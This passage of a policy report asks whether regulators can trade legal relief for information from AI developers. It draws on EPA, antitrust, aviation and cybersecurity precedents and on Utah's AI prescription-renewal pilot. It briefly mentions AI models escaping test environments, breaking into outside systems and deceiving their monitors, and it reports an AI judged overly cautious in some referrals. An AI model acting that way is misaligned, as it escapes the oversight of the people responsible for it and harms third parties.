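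Legislators would also have to protect developers that misjudge what they must report. Suppose a developer volunteers an ambiguous incident after a month, and the state decides that the law required a report within 72 hours. The developer would face the concealment penalty because it had come forward. A rule that treats good-faith reports of doubtful cases as voluntary would avoid this, but some developers would use it to excuse late reports of clear cases.

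### What is left to buy

Each new disclosure requirement leaves regulators with less to gain from offering forbearance. Under SB 3444, an Illinois bill from February 2026, developers would get immunity in return for a published safety protocol and summaries of their risk assessments. In May the legislature passed SB 315, which requires both from large developers, adds incident reports and audits, and leaves existing rights to sue intact. OpenAI backed both bills. Since large developers will have to produce the documents anyway, the state would gain almost nothing by offering them immunity in return.

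Illinois's SB 315 passed by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Anthropic supported the bill, saying that it turns practices that leading labs "already follow voluntarily" into a baseline for all of them. This is good evidence that legislators can get published frameworks without offering forbearance, but much weaker evidence that they could get information the leading developers want to keep private. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found similar core elements in Michigan and Massachusetts bills and said that they were influencing a possible federal bill, which would leave regulators even less to gain by offering forbearance.

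A regulator could still offer relief in exchange for reports of near misses and of break-ins below the legal thresholds, detailed logs, unredacted audit reports and early access to unreleased models. Smaller developers have more left to offer because fewer of the duties apply to them. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with models below the computing threshold, but do not reward them for it. Much of this information is hard to define in a statute, and some of it may be more useful than anything the law now requires.

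A disclosure mandate also creates new violations for a regulator to forgive. Under the state laws, this gives regulators little extra leverage, because a large developer will not reveal much to escape a $1 million fine. The European Commission has far more leverage because the EU's fines are larger.

Voluntary reports that show officials what they have been missing may also lead to new duties. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require every developer to disclose next year what one of them volunteered this year. That would be good for the state, but a developer that expected it would have less reason to volunteer.

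## Does the promise of relief bring out information?

Regulators in other industries have for decades offered relief to companies that report their own violations, and researchers have checked some of the results. They have studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy more closely than most. In the early 1990s several companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless were producing illegal emissions, and told regulators. The companies were fined, even though regulators might never have found the problems on their own. The best-known case involved the brewer Coors in Colorado. Industry complained, some states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court, and the EPA adopted the policy in 1995.

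An EPA fine recovers whatever the company saved by breaking the rule and adds a punitive part, called the "gravity" component. Under the Audit Policy, the EPA drops the whole punitive part if the company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent another. If the company found the violation some other way, the EPA cuts the punitive part by 75%. Repeat violations don't qualify, nor do those that caused or might cause serious harm, and the company must come forward before the government or a plaintiff prompts it. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The EPA cited these totals as proof that the policy worked.

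### What companies told the EPA

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with cases from the EPA's ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations companies disclosed under the policy, against 17% of those the EPA found itself. Companies rarely disclosed actual emissions.

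Three large cases supplied 1,493 of the 3,400 violations. In one of them, the telephone company GTE admitted that it had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, which the EPA counted as 511 violations. But even if all 1,493 were paperwork failures, so were roughly 85% of the rest.

Paperwork violations can matter, since firefighters need to know where acid is stored. So Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines that the EPA would have charged before any discount, and these too suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, which explains some of this, but not why so few ordinary emissions violations were self-reported.

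The structure of the discount offers another explanation. In an invented example, a company has a 10% chance of being caught and would have to fix the violation whether it disclosed the problem or the EPA found it.

| | Missing paperwork | Missing pollution control |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive part of the fine | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Savings the company must repay | $1,000 | $3 million |
| Cost of fixing the violation | $500 | $5 million |
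| Average cost of staying silent | $5,150 | $0.9 million |
| Cost of reporting, with the punitive part waived | $1,500 | $8 million |

A company may report a paperwork violation but hide pollution that is expensive to fix, even though the EPA would forgive the punitive part of the fine in both cases. Relief from punishment matters most when the punishment is most of what the company would pay, so it barely affects the decision when the repair is expensive. A frontier developer that reported a serious flaw in its safeguards might have to delay a release to fix it, and the delay could easily cost more than any fine a regulator offered to waive.

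### What prompts a company to report

Companies seem most likely to come forward when they expect the regulator to catch them. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) summarises the pair's earlier research on the Audit Policy, which found that a facility was more likely to report itself if inspectors had visited recently or if the EPA had prosecuted it or singled it out in a campaign. The paper also cites evidence that companies disclose more in industries and regions with many inspections. The EPA sometimes made the threat explicit, as when it wrote to small steel mills urging them to report their violations before it and the states began inspecting such mills more often.

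By contrast, *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy and had been caught breaking an environmental law. This design may have hidden an effect, because inspectors presumably caught many of the companies in the comparison group, so that group would have had plenty of inspections too. Companies that had not been caught would make a better comparison group, but nobody knows which of them had something to report.

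Large companies used the policy more than small ones, perhaps because they can afford regular audits. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where the companies with the most to disclose are large and already run many tests on their models.

If companies come forward because they fear inspection, relief can't replace inspections. The EPA once said it hoped self-policing would make formal investigation and enforcement unnecessary, but Toffel and Short concluded from their earlier work that regulators have to spend a lot on enforcement before firms will report themselves. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the enforcement authority must also keep examining companies that stay silent.

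### What a self-report reveals about the company

A regulator may learn something useful about a company even from its report of a trivial violation. The company has probably been looking for violations, and it has accepted some risk by drawing attention to itself. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning an act that is worth doing mainly for those who have the quality it advertises. A published code of conduct is a poor signal because a careless company can write one as easily as a careful company can.

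Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether self-reporting was a reliable signal. Among facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, they matched each one that had reported itself with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had self-reported. They followed both groups for up to five years.

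Facilities that reported themselves later had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from a starting average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often. Both effects came from facilities with clean records, which had 23% fewer releases and 23% fewer inspections. Among facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, neither releases nor inspections fell by a statistically significant amount.

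The evidence that clean facilities improved more than the others is borderline (p = 0.06). Facilities also report their own accidental releases to the EPA, so a fall in reported releases could partly reflect worse reporting, although a company that had just committed to regular audits would probably report more carefully. Matching on past records can't rule out that facilities chose to self-report because a new manager was already improving them. In the chemical industry, facilities that used the policy later had much the same emissions as those that did not, and formal enforcement better predicted reductions.

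*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) concludes that firms that reported themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, which suggests that they deserved the lighter enforcement. The evidence on compliance is harder to interpret, because a regulator that inspects a company less will find fewer violations there.

EPA staff disagreed about how to interpret self-reports. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward, while another thought that a facility with one mistake probably had others. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a red flag. An AI developer deciding whether to report would want to know how the regulator's staff would interpret its disclosure.

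So many companies reported minor violations that the EPA had trouble resolving cases promptly, as it acknowledged in 2015. That year it responded by launching an online system that processes certain routine disclosures automatically.

### Cartels and the race to confess

Regulators have an advantage with price-fixing that they lack with pollution, because several companies share the secret and any of them can report the rest. The US Justice Department had a leniency programme for cartels for years before 1993, but companies seldom used it. In August 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and extended it to that company's executives if they cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to one a month or more. The second company to confess can't get the same deal, so even a company whose only fear is that a partner will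 confess has a reason to go first.

A surge in applications shows that the offer brought out confessions, but it doesn't show that price-fixing became less common. Nobody can count secret cartels, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model of how cartels form and collapse and tested its predictions against every indictment and similar charge over a 20-year period. If leniency works, the number of cartels that prosecutors discover should jump at first, as existing cartels confess, and later fall below its old level, as fewer companies form new ones. The data were consistent with both better detection and better deterrence.

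A fall in discoveries could also mean that the remaining cartels had become better at hiding. Miller studied one reform in one country, and penalties for price-fixing were rising in the same period, so it is difficult to say how much of the change came from leniency. The evidence from Europe is less encouraging. Data for 1990 to 2003 showed no sign that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme had made collusion harder, though the Commission substantially revised the programme in 2002, too late for the data to show much about the new version.

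Leniency can also backfire. Most models assume that prosecutors keep catching other cartels at the same rate, but a small staff busy with confessions may have less time to look for companies that haven't confessed. Some laboratory experiments have found that leniency reduces the number of cartels but raises prices in those that do form. A badly designed programme can help a cartel hold together, because members can threaten to report anyone who undercuts the agreed price. Rewarding only the first company to confess reduces that danger.

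Antitrust is probably the best evidence that relief can bring out serious wrongdoing, but it works there because several firms share a secret and each fears that another will confess first. When a model escapes its test environment, the developer has no partners in the violation who might do so. Its employees, outside testers, cloud providers or victims could still report the incident, and a regulator could create a similar race by offering the developer a reduced penalty only until one of them does. That offer would depend on whistleblower protection, since a developer has little reason to hurry if nobody else is free to talk.

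### Pilots, airlines and Southwest

Aviation has tried two forms of the trade, one for individuals and one for companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975 so that pilots, air traffic controllers and others could report errors and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes details that identify the reporter before it shares a report, and it has no power to punish anyone.

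The protection is limited. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation. It will waive the fine or suspension only if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was not deliberate and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. Even so, people in aviation now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year.

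Pilots file some of those reports as insurance, when they think a controller may have noticed their mistake. The total shows that people will report to a body they trust, but it is weak evidence of whether the reports have made flying safer. Toffel and Short (2008) cite a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that, almost three decades after the system began, the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring its effectiveness.

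Under a separate programme, airlines report their own violations directly to the FAA. If a violation was inadvertent and the FAA did not already know about it, the agency can close the case with a letter of correction instead of a fine. The airline must stop the violation immediately and adopt a lasting solution. This is much closer to the bargain that people propose for AI, because the company is named and the agency that receives the report also enforces the rules.

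In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of some of its Boeing 737s. It had flown 46 of these aircraft on almost 60,000 flights since the previous June. The programme required the airline to ground the planes until mechanics had checked them, but the FAA inspector who oversaw the airline's maintenance accepted the disclosure and let them keep flying. They made another 1,451 flights over nine days, and when mechanics inspected them, they found cracks in six.

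The case became public because two other FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, took their concerns to Congress and testified to a House committee in April 2008. The Transportation Department's inspector general told the same hearing that the FAA office overseeing Southwest had become too close to the airline. The office had repeatedly accepted disclosures of missed safety requirements without making sure that the airline had fixed the underlying problem. The committee's chairman, James Oberstar, argued that the FAA had come to treat airlines as its customers. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. Congress later required the FAA to check that an airline's solution is adequate and to have a supervisor review each disclosure. It also restricted inspectors from going to work for the airlines they had overseen.

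The promise of relief did bring out the information in this case. The airline told the FAA about a dangerous violation that the agency had missed for nine months. But the inspector then treated the disclosure as enough, and the airline could keep doing what it had just admitted was illegal. A regulator that offers a developer relief for reporting a dangerous model should therefore make the relief depend on what the developer does next, such as withdrawing the model, and should have someone other than the official who accepted the report check that the developer has done it.

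### Protection without a threat

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tested what happens when companies get protection for sharing information but face no penalty for silence. Companies had said they were afraid to share information about cyberattacks because it might lead to lawsuits, so Congress protected them from liability when they shared technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, under the act's terms. It also exempted the information from public-records requests and antitrust law, and restricted regulators from using it in enforcement actions against the company that supplied it. In 2016, the Department of Homeland Security opened an automated system to collect the data and send it to everyone who had joined.

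Companies were more interested in receiving information than in sharing it. By mid-2018 about 190 companies and other organisations outside the federal government had connected to the system, but only six were sharing information through it. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the information was of limited use, partly because there were so few contributors. The same office later found that the number of shared indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of that drop occurred because a federal agency stopped contributing, so it shows how heavily the system depended on a single source but isn't evidence about companies.

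The protection removed one reason to withhold information but gave companies no incentive to share it. A company that contributed nothing received the same warnings as one that contributed a lot, and it risked no penalty. Many companies already shared warnings with industry groups that they knew and trusted. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, with the requirement taking effect once the government had written detailed rules. It still gave them legal protection for what they reported.

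This is a discouraging precedent for proposals to protect AI developers from liability in exchange for voluntary reports. The information here was also fairly harmless to the company, since a list of malicious addresses doesn't reveal the company's own failures. A report that a developer's model had deceived its monitors would be much more damaging to the developer.

### Which of these conditions AI developers face

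The programmes that brought out useful information had at least one of three features: a credible threat to anyone who stayed silent, a steady supply of small events to report, or a recipient the reporter trusted.

| Programme | Risk of staying silent | What people or companies report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Inspection and a fine | Many violations, mostly minor | The enforcing agency |
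| Cartel leniency | Another member confesses first | A rare and serious crime | The prosecutor |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | A suspended licence | Frequent errors and near misses | NASA, which can't punish |
| Airline voluntary disclosure | Inspection and a fine | Missed maintenance and similar failures | The enforcing agency |
| Cyber-threat sharing | None | Frequent technical warnings | A department many firms hardly knew |

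Not all three are necessary. Companies confess price-fixing to the prosecutor, whom they have good reason to fear, because staying silent is riskier. When the threat is weaker, who receives the report matters more, and the events people are willing to report tend to be less serious.

For AI, the threat of enforcement is weak in most places. The American states' fines are small. The European Commission can impose far larger ones, but it still has to find out about violations, and so far the public has learned of the most alarming incidents from the developers themselves. Outsiders are more likely to detect a model breaking into someone else's systems, because the victim may notice, though the victims Anthropic contacted had not. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a model disobeying instructions inside its developer's own network.

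Small, repeated events are easier to find. Anthropic's review found about one break-in for every 47,000 test runs, and lesser failures are presumably much more common. Developers run such tests constantly, so in principle they could report near misses regularly, as pilots do to NASA. However, AI developers don't share a settled idea of which errors are worth reporting, as pilots largely do. One company may log a model's attempt to get around a restriction as a safety incident, and another may treat it as an ordinary bug.

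The federal testing center has been the body most like NASA. It has technical staff and no power to punish. Developers have trusted it with unreleased models, but the request that its officials report informally to a White House office may damage that trust. The state agencies that receive incident reports have little history with AI developers.

NASA's method of protecting reporters would also work less well. It can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only about five leading frontier developers, and competitors could often guess which one had sent a report. A system for individual researchers might preserve more anonymity, but pilots usually report their own mistakes, while researchers would often be reporting their employer's. Relief for the company would do little to encourage such reports, because the researchers would need protection from the company.

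### How to test the trade for AI

Researchers could test whether relief brings out information by comparing the incident reports that developers file before and after a regulator changes the protection it offers. In Europe, the AI Office's year of leniency for signatories of its code ended in August 2026, but the Commission gained its power to impose fines at the same time, so either could explain a change in the number of reports after that.

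The American states will be hard to compare because the same few companies operate in all of them, and a developer that reports an incident to New York will probably report it to California too. A regulator could learn more by protecting one category of incident first. For example, it could promise not to penalise developers for failures they report from internal tests, and leave the rules for released products unchanged. If reports about internal tests then rose while reports about released products stayed level, the protection would be the most likely explanation.

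The small number of developers is a problem here too. If five companies together reported 20 incidents in one year and 25 in the next, the increase could easily be chance, though a rise to 40 probably would not be. The regulator would also have to watch for more than a year, since a new protection may first bring out a backlog of old incidents, as the EPA's one-time amnesty for unreported toxic-substance studies did.

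A count of reports leaves out the incidents that developers kept to themselves, and finding those means checking the developers' internal records. If Illinois gave its outside auditors access to the logs, they could take a random sample of incidents and check what share had been reported to the state. If that share rose after the regulator introduced a protection, relief would have brought out information that developers had been withholding. If it stayed the same while the number of reports rose, developers might be having more incidents.

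The auditor should also record how serious each incident was, as Pfaff and Sanchirico did by comparing fines. Otherwise, a regulator could easily mistake many reports of late filings and labelling errors for success, as the EPA seems to have done with the battery disclosures.

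## Does the information make regulators more capable?

Information from a company makes a regulator more capable only if its officials learn something new and use it, either to supervise the company more closely or to write a better rule for everyone. Two American regulators have traded forbearance for information about AI products long enough to show some results. The CFPB did so with the lender Upstart, and Utah is doing so with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions.

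### Upstart's credit model

Upstart's model considered an applicant's education and work history as well as the usual credit file. Regulators worry about such data because it can stand in for race or sex. Under its 2017 no-action letter, Upstart agreed to tell the CFPB how it decided which applications to approve, how it limited the risks to borrowers, and whether its model gave more people access to credit.

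The Bureau published some results in August 2019. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at annual rates that were 16% lower on average, and approved people with credit scores between 620 and 660 about twice as often. The Bureau also said the tests had shown no disparities by race, sex or age that called for further analysis under the plan it had agreed with Upstart.

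The Bureau could hardly have learned this without Upstart's help, since only Upstart could run its model on its own applicants. But Upstart also built the conventional model it used for comparison, and a better one would have narrowed the gap between the two. The results also described a version of its own model that Upstart later wanted to change.

Upstart wanted to add new variables to its model, and in 2022 it gave up its letter rather than wait for the CFPB to examine them. By then the company had been giving the Bureau information for more than four years. New variables can change how a model treats some groups of borrowers, and officials can find out only by testing it again, so the Bureau's need for more time does not necessarily mean that its staff were weak. But Upstart's bank partners had lent $11.8 billion in 2021, so a delay could have been expensive.

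The Bureau does not appear to have based any rule on what Upstart reported. It judged its no-action programme ineffective and closed it the same year. A new policy revived the letters in January 2025 but lasted only until May, apparently without producing any. An agency that keeps opening and closing a programme will struggle to keep staff who know how to examine a credit model.

### What Doctronic received and what it promised

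Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence on whether and how a rule should change.

Doctronic runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. It signed its agreement in October 2025 and opened the service in January 2026. A Utah resident who needs a refill proves their identity, photographs the old label or pill bottle, and answers the AI's questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The AI checks a national prescription database and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. At first it could renew prescriptions for about 190 common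 drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and birth control. It can't renew prescriptions for controlled substances, start a new treatment or change a dose.

State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action against Doctronic over these prescription renewals for unlicensed practice or under certain telehealth rules. The promise also covers the doctors named on the prescriptions, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. It lasts 12 months but ends early if Doctronic breaks the terms.

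The relief binds only the Division, so injured patients and the rest of the state government can still sue. Doctronic must cover any claims against the two agencies that arise from its work. It also needs written approval to mention the agreement in advertising, which guards against customers mistaking the relief for an endorsement. However, the state itself announced a "groundbreaking partnership" with the company.

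In return, Doctronic sends the Office a report every month. The report has to include:

- how many renewal requests the AI accepted and how many it denied;
- how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed;
- trends that the company's own doctors have noticed;
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with patients' names removed;
- information about complaints.

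The random sample is the most useful item, because a company that picked its own examples would probably pick flattering ones, but Doctronic draws the sample itself. It must also report any patient harm it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline for these reports. A final report, due within 30 days of the end of the agreement, must list injuries, complaints and lawsuits.

Either side may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so Doctronic could leave as Upstart did. But Upstart could keep lending without its letter and lost only some legal certainty. If Doctronic left and continued the same activity, the Division could immediately take enforcement action against it. Utah therefore has more power over Doctronic than the CFPB had over Upstart, and it can ask for more information during the trial.

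Utah's agreement is weaker on model changes. Upstart had to notify the CFPB before significantly changing its model, but Doctronic has no such duty. The Office must approve changes to Doctronic's written proposal, but the company already anticipated regular updates to the AI in that proposal. Doctronic could therefore change the AI without a clear duty to tell anyone, and the evidence officials had collected would then describe an older version.

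### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in steps:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly, and doctors review all of them afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, along with quarterly checks of the cases that the AI passed to a doctor.

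Doctronic committed to measuring how often doctors agreed with the AI, how often patients or pharmacists asked for a human, and how often prescriptions reached the pharmacy. But the agreement set no pass marks, such as a rate of disagreement between doctors and the AI that would keep the pilot in its first phase.

Even a perfect record in the first phase would have been weak evidence. If doctors review 250 cases and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). Spreading 250 patients over 190 drugs also leaves fewer than two patients per drug on average, so a problem with one drug could easily have gone unnoticed.

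The Office later changed this part of the agreement. Each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the Office's approval.

In the third phase, an error that causes no complaint has at most a 10% chance of being in the month's sample. Random sampling at that rate is good for estimating how often a system fails, but it will miss most of the patients affected.

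### The first five months

Before the pilot, the Office had little direct evidence about AI renewals. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI and a clinician reached the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The study also tested diagnosis in new patients, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

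In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% to a doctor, who judged the referral appropriate in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in the rest.

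| Of every 100 requests | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6, because the doctor wanted more information |
| AI passed the case to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9, because the AI was too cautious |

The doctors agreed with the AI in about 85 of every 100 cases, and most of the disagreements were about excessive caution. Officials had not known this. It suggests that the AI was not simply approving everything, a reasonable fear when a company wants customers to come back.

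But the doctors who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare noted that the small sample also limits the findings. The Office has started an independent review.

The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the reviewing doctor probably would not have known about it either, and would have recorded agreement. A high rate of agreement shows that the AI reasons much as a doctor would from the same notes, but it is much weaker evidence that the notes were complete.

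The state also reported that 97% of renewals had approval from at least one doctor. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals for which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Nobody rechecked the 91% that the first doctor had approved, where a missed danger would do the most harm.

The Office wrote in its data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and added that it was not rushing to reduce the caution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, responded differently to the same figures, telling Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. A retuned system would need new evidence. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned of this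 kind of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

The results also did not show whether patients benefited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience and service in several languages. After about three months, the Office had received two monthly reports and had agreed with Doctronic to collect the main safety figures first and evidence on costs and public health later. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had graded its disagreements with doctors as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to make the AI misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the Office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

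Starting with safety was sensible, but the state had suspended its rules mainly on the theory that easier refills would keep people on their medicines. Until it measures whether they do, it can't tell whether the risk is worth taking.

### The medical board's protest

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only once the system was live. Its chair, Alan Smith, said that he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news and "were essentially told" that they had no say, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A five-member board of AI specialists oversaw the programme, and none of them was a doctor.

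The medical objection was that a doctor renewing a prescription is supposed to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the medicine still works. Without that review, the members wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians made a similar point to the board, adding that a refill request can be a chance to notice that someone's condition is getting worse.

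The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the two agencies pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and suggested many changes, a large number of which the state had adopted. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested in a footnote that members should have agreed on their letter at a public meeting.

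This was a fair answer about the first phase, but the board's concern went beyond that phase because the pilot is meant to find out whether doctors can stop checking every renewal. The agencies did offer to let the board review the data on how often doctors agreed with the AI, comment on future proposals and recommend specialists. The Office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

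### What the state changed

Two weeks after the protest, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the database Doctronic uses lists the prescriptions a patient has filled, but not laboratory results, a recent pregnancy, a new diagnosis or a note that another doctor has stopped the drug.

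The Office then compared Doctronic with ordinary practice, where doctors often renew prescriptions with little more information than Doctronic has. Utah pharmacists may already dispense a 30-day emergency refill without a doctor's approval, and telehealth doctors regularly renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. But the Office conceded that these comparisons are limited, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. It also accepted that missing records matter most in the treatment of chronic illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

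It considered three options:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | The Office's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| A | Get the patient's record, or hold a free video visit, before renewing | Many patients would lose access, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care doctor |
| B | Recommend one or the other, and record the reason if the patient declines both | Some renewals would still go ahead without records |
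| C | Carry on as before | The information gap would remain, and nobody would learn why |

The memorandum recommended option B, partly because it would produce data on why patients do not share their records. It also argued that the agreement already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. This second argument is the weakest part of the memorandum. The opening section gives kidney tests for people taking metformin, a diabetes drug, as an example of what a record would add, but metformin is on Doctronic's list. The list also includes several statins, for which the memorandum says liver tests are relevant.

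The Office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." The terms limited any claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and the Office wanted that limit lifted for renewal decisions. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list, and the company has since dropped it along with butalbital, a headache medicine. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the memorandum called for questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit at around 90 days, and recent laboratory results on file.

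These are real improvements, but the memorandum attributes hardly any of them to Doctronic's monthly reports. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised the drug list. The terms of service were on the company's website. Critics of the pilot had raised the problem of missing records, which the Office analysed using published studies and existing refill law. It cited none of the agreement rates Doctronic had reported.

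The trade still deserves some credit. The state published the agreement with the full list of drugs, which gave doctors and pharmacists something specific to criticise, and probably no one would have studied the problem so closely without the service. But the Office learned more by letting experts see the terms than by reading the company's figures, and that lesson applies to AI bargains in general. A confidential agreement with the same monthly reports would probably have left flecainide on the list.

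### New pilots and outside evaluators

When the State of Utah presented its undated *Healthcare AI* slides to the medical board, the Office had about 40 new proposals to assess. The state asked the board to help, and listed an advisory group of clinicians, researchers and policy experts. The group included Mello, who had criticised the Doctronic agreement in a medical journal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also recruited unpaid health professionals to review proposals of 20 to 50 pages. According to its *Call for Reviewers* (2026), they give their assessment within about a week, usually in a conversation with a member of staff. The Office was particularly short of reviewers in primary care, the field that handles most long-term prescriptions. It keeps reviewers' names secret unless they ask for credit. This may make them franker, but outsiders can't check whether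 anonymous reviewers have a financial interest in the result.

Volunteers can give an agency expertise it could not afford to hire. But they take that expertise with them when they leave, and someone in the Office still has to decide between them when they disagree.

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The pilots cover postpartum physical therapy, acne care and prescription renewals (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health's AI may write a patient's first prescription for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

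The Office has made the conditions for these newer pilots considerably stricter than those in Doctronic's original agreement.

| | Doctronic, as signed in 2025 | Pilots that start new treatment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a prescription goes out | One doctor, for the first 250 patients | Two independent doctors, for every prescription in the first stage |
| Pass mark for the next stage | None | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops, over hundreds of cases |
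| Long-term checks | 5% to 10% of renewals a month | At least 10% a month, plus every case of reported harm |
| Deadline for reporting severe harm | None | 24 hours, after which doctors go back to reviewing everything |
| Who checks the company's figures | Not specified | Independent auditors and academic health organisations |

Having two doctors review the same prescriptions fixes a flaw in the Doctronic results. The state told the medical board that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other, but showing this properly requires two doctors to judge the same cases, including those the first one approved.

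The table is the best evidence that Utah's regulators have become more capable. They wrote a vague agreement, received criticism and data, and then wrote a better one. The stricter terms may have another explanation, since starting a treatment is riskier than renewing one and would have justified them anyway. But the Office also plans to have outside evaluators vet all new proposals, and it tightened Doctronic's own terms while that pilot was running. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the programme. If they supply independent reviewers, the Office will depend less on what companies say about themselves.

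So far the Office has used what it has learned to change agreements with individual companies, but not Utah's general rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. Only the legislature and agencies with rulemaking authority can change that rule. The Office has asked the medical board to help compare four long-term models: AI working under a doctor's supervision, a licence for AI similar to a doctor's, approval through clinical trials, and continuous monitoring throughout a system's life.

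Utah also passed rules for mental health chatbots in 2025, which limit what they may do with personal information and require them to disclose that they are AI. Before that, the Office had studied AI in mental health and made recommendations to legislators. It had also signed its first mitigation agreement, with ElizaChat, which was developing a wellness app for teenagers, so it is hard to separate the study's influence on the law from the agreement's. But the Utah Department of Commerce described the related guidance for therapists as the product of a study carried out with the licensing division. A regulator can learn from such a study without suspending any rules.

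### Precertification and Europe's sandboxes

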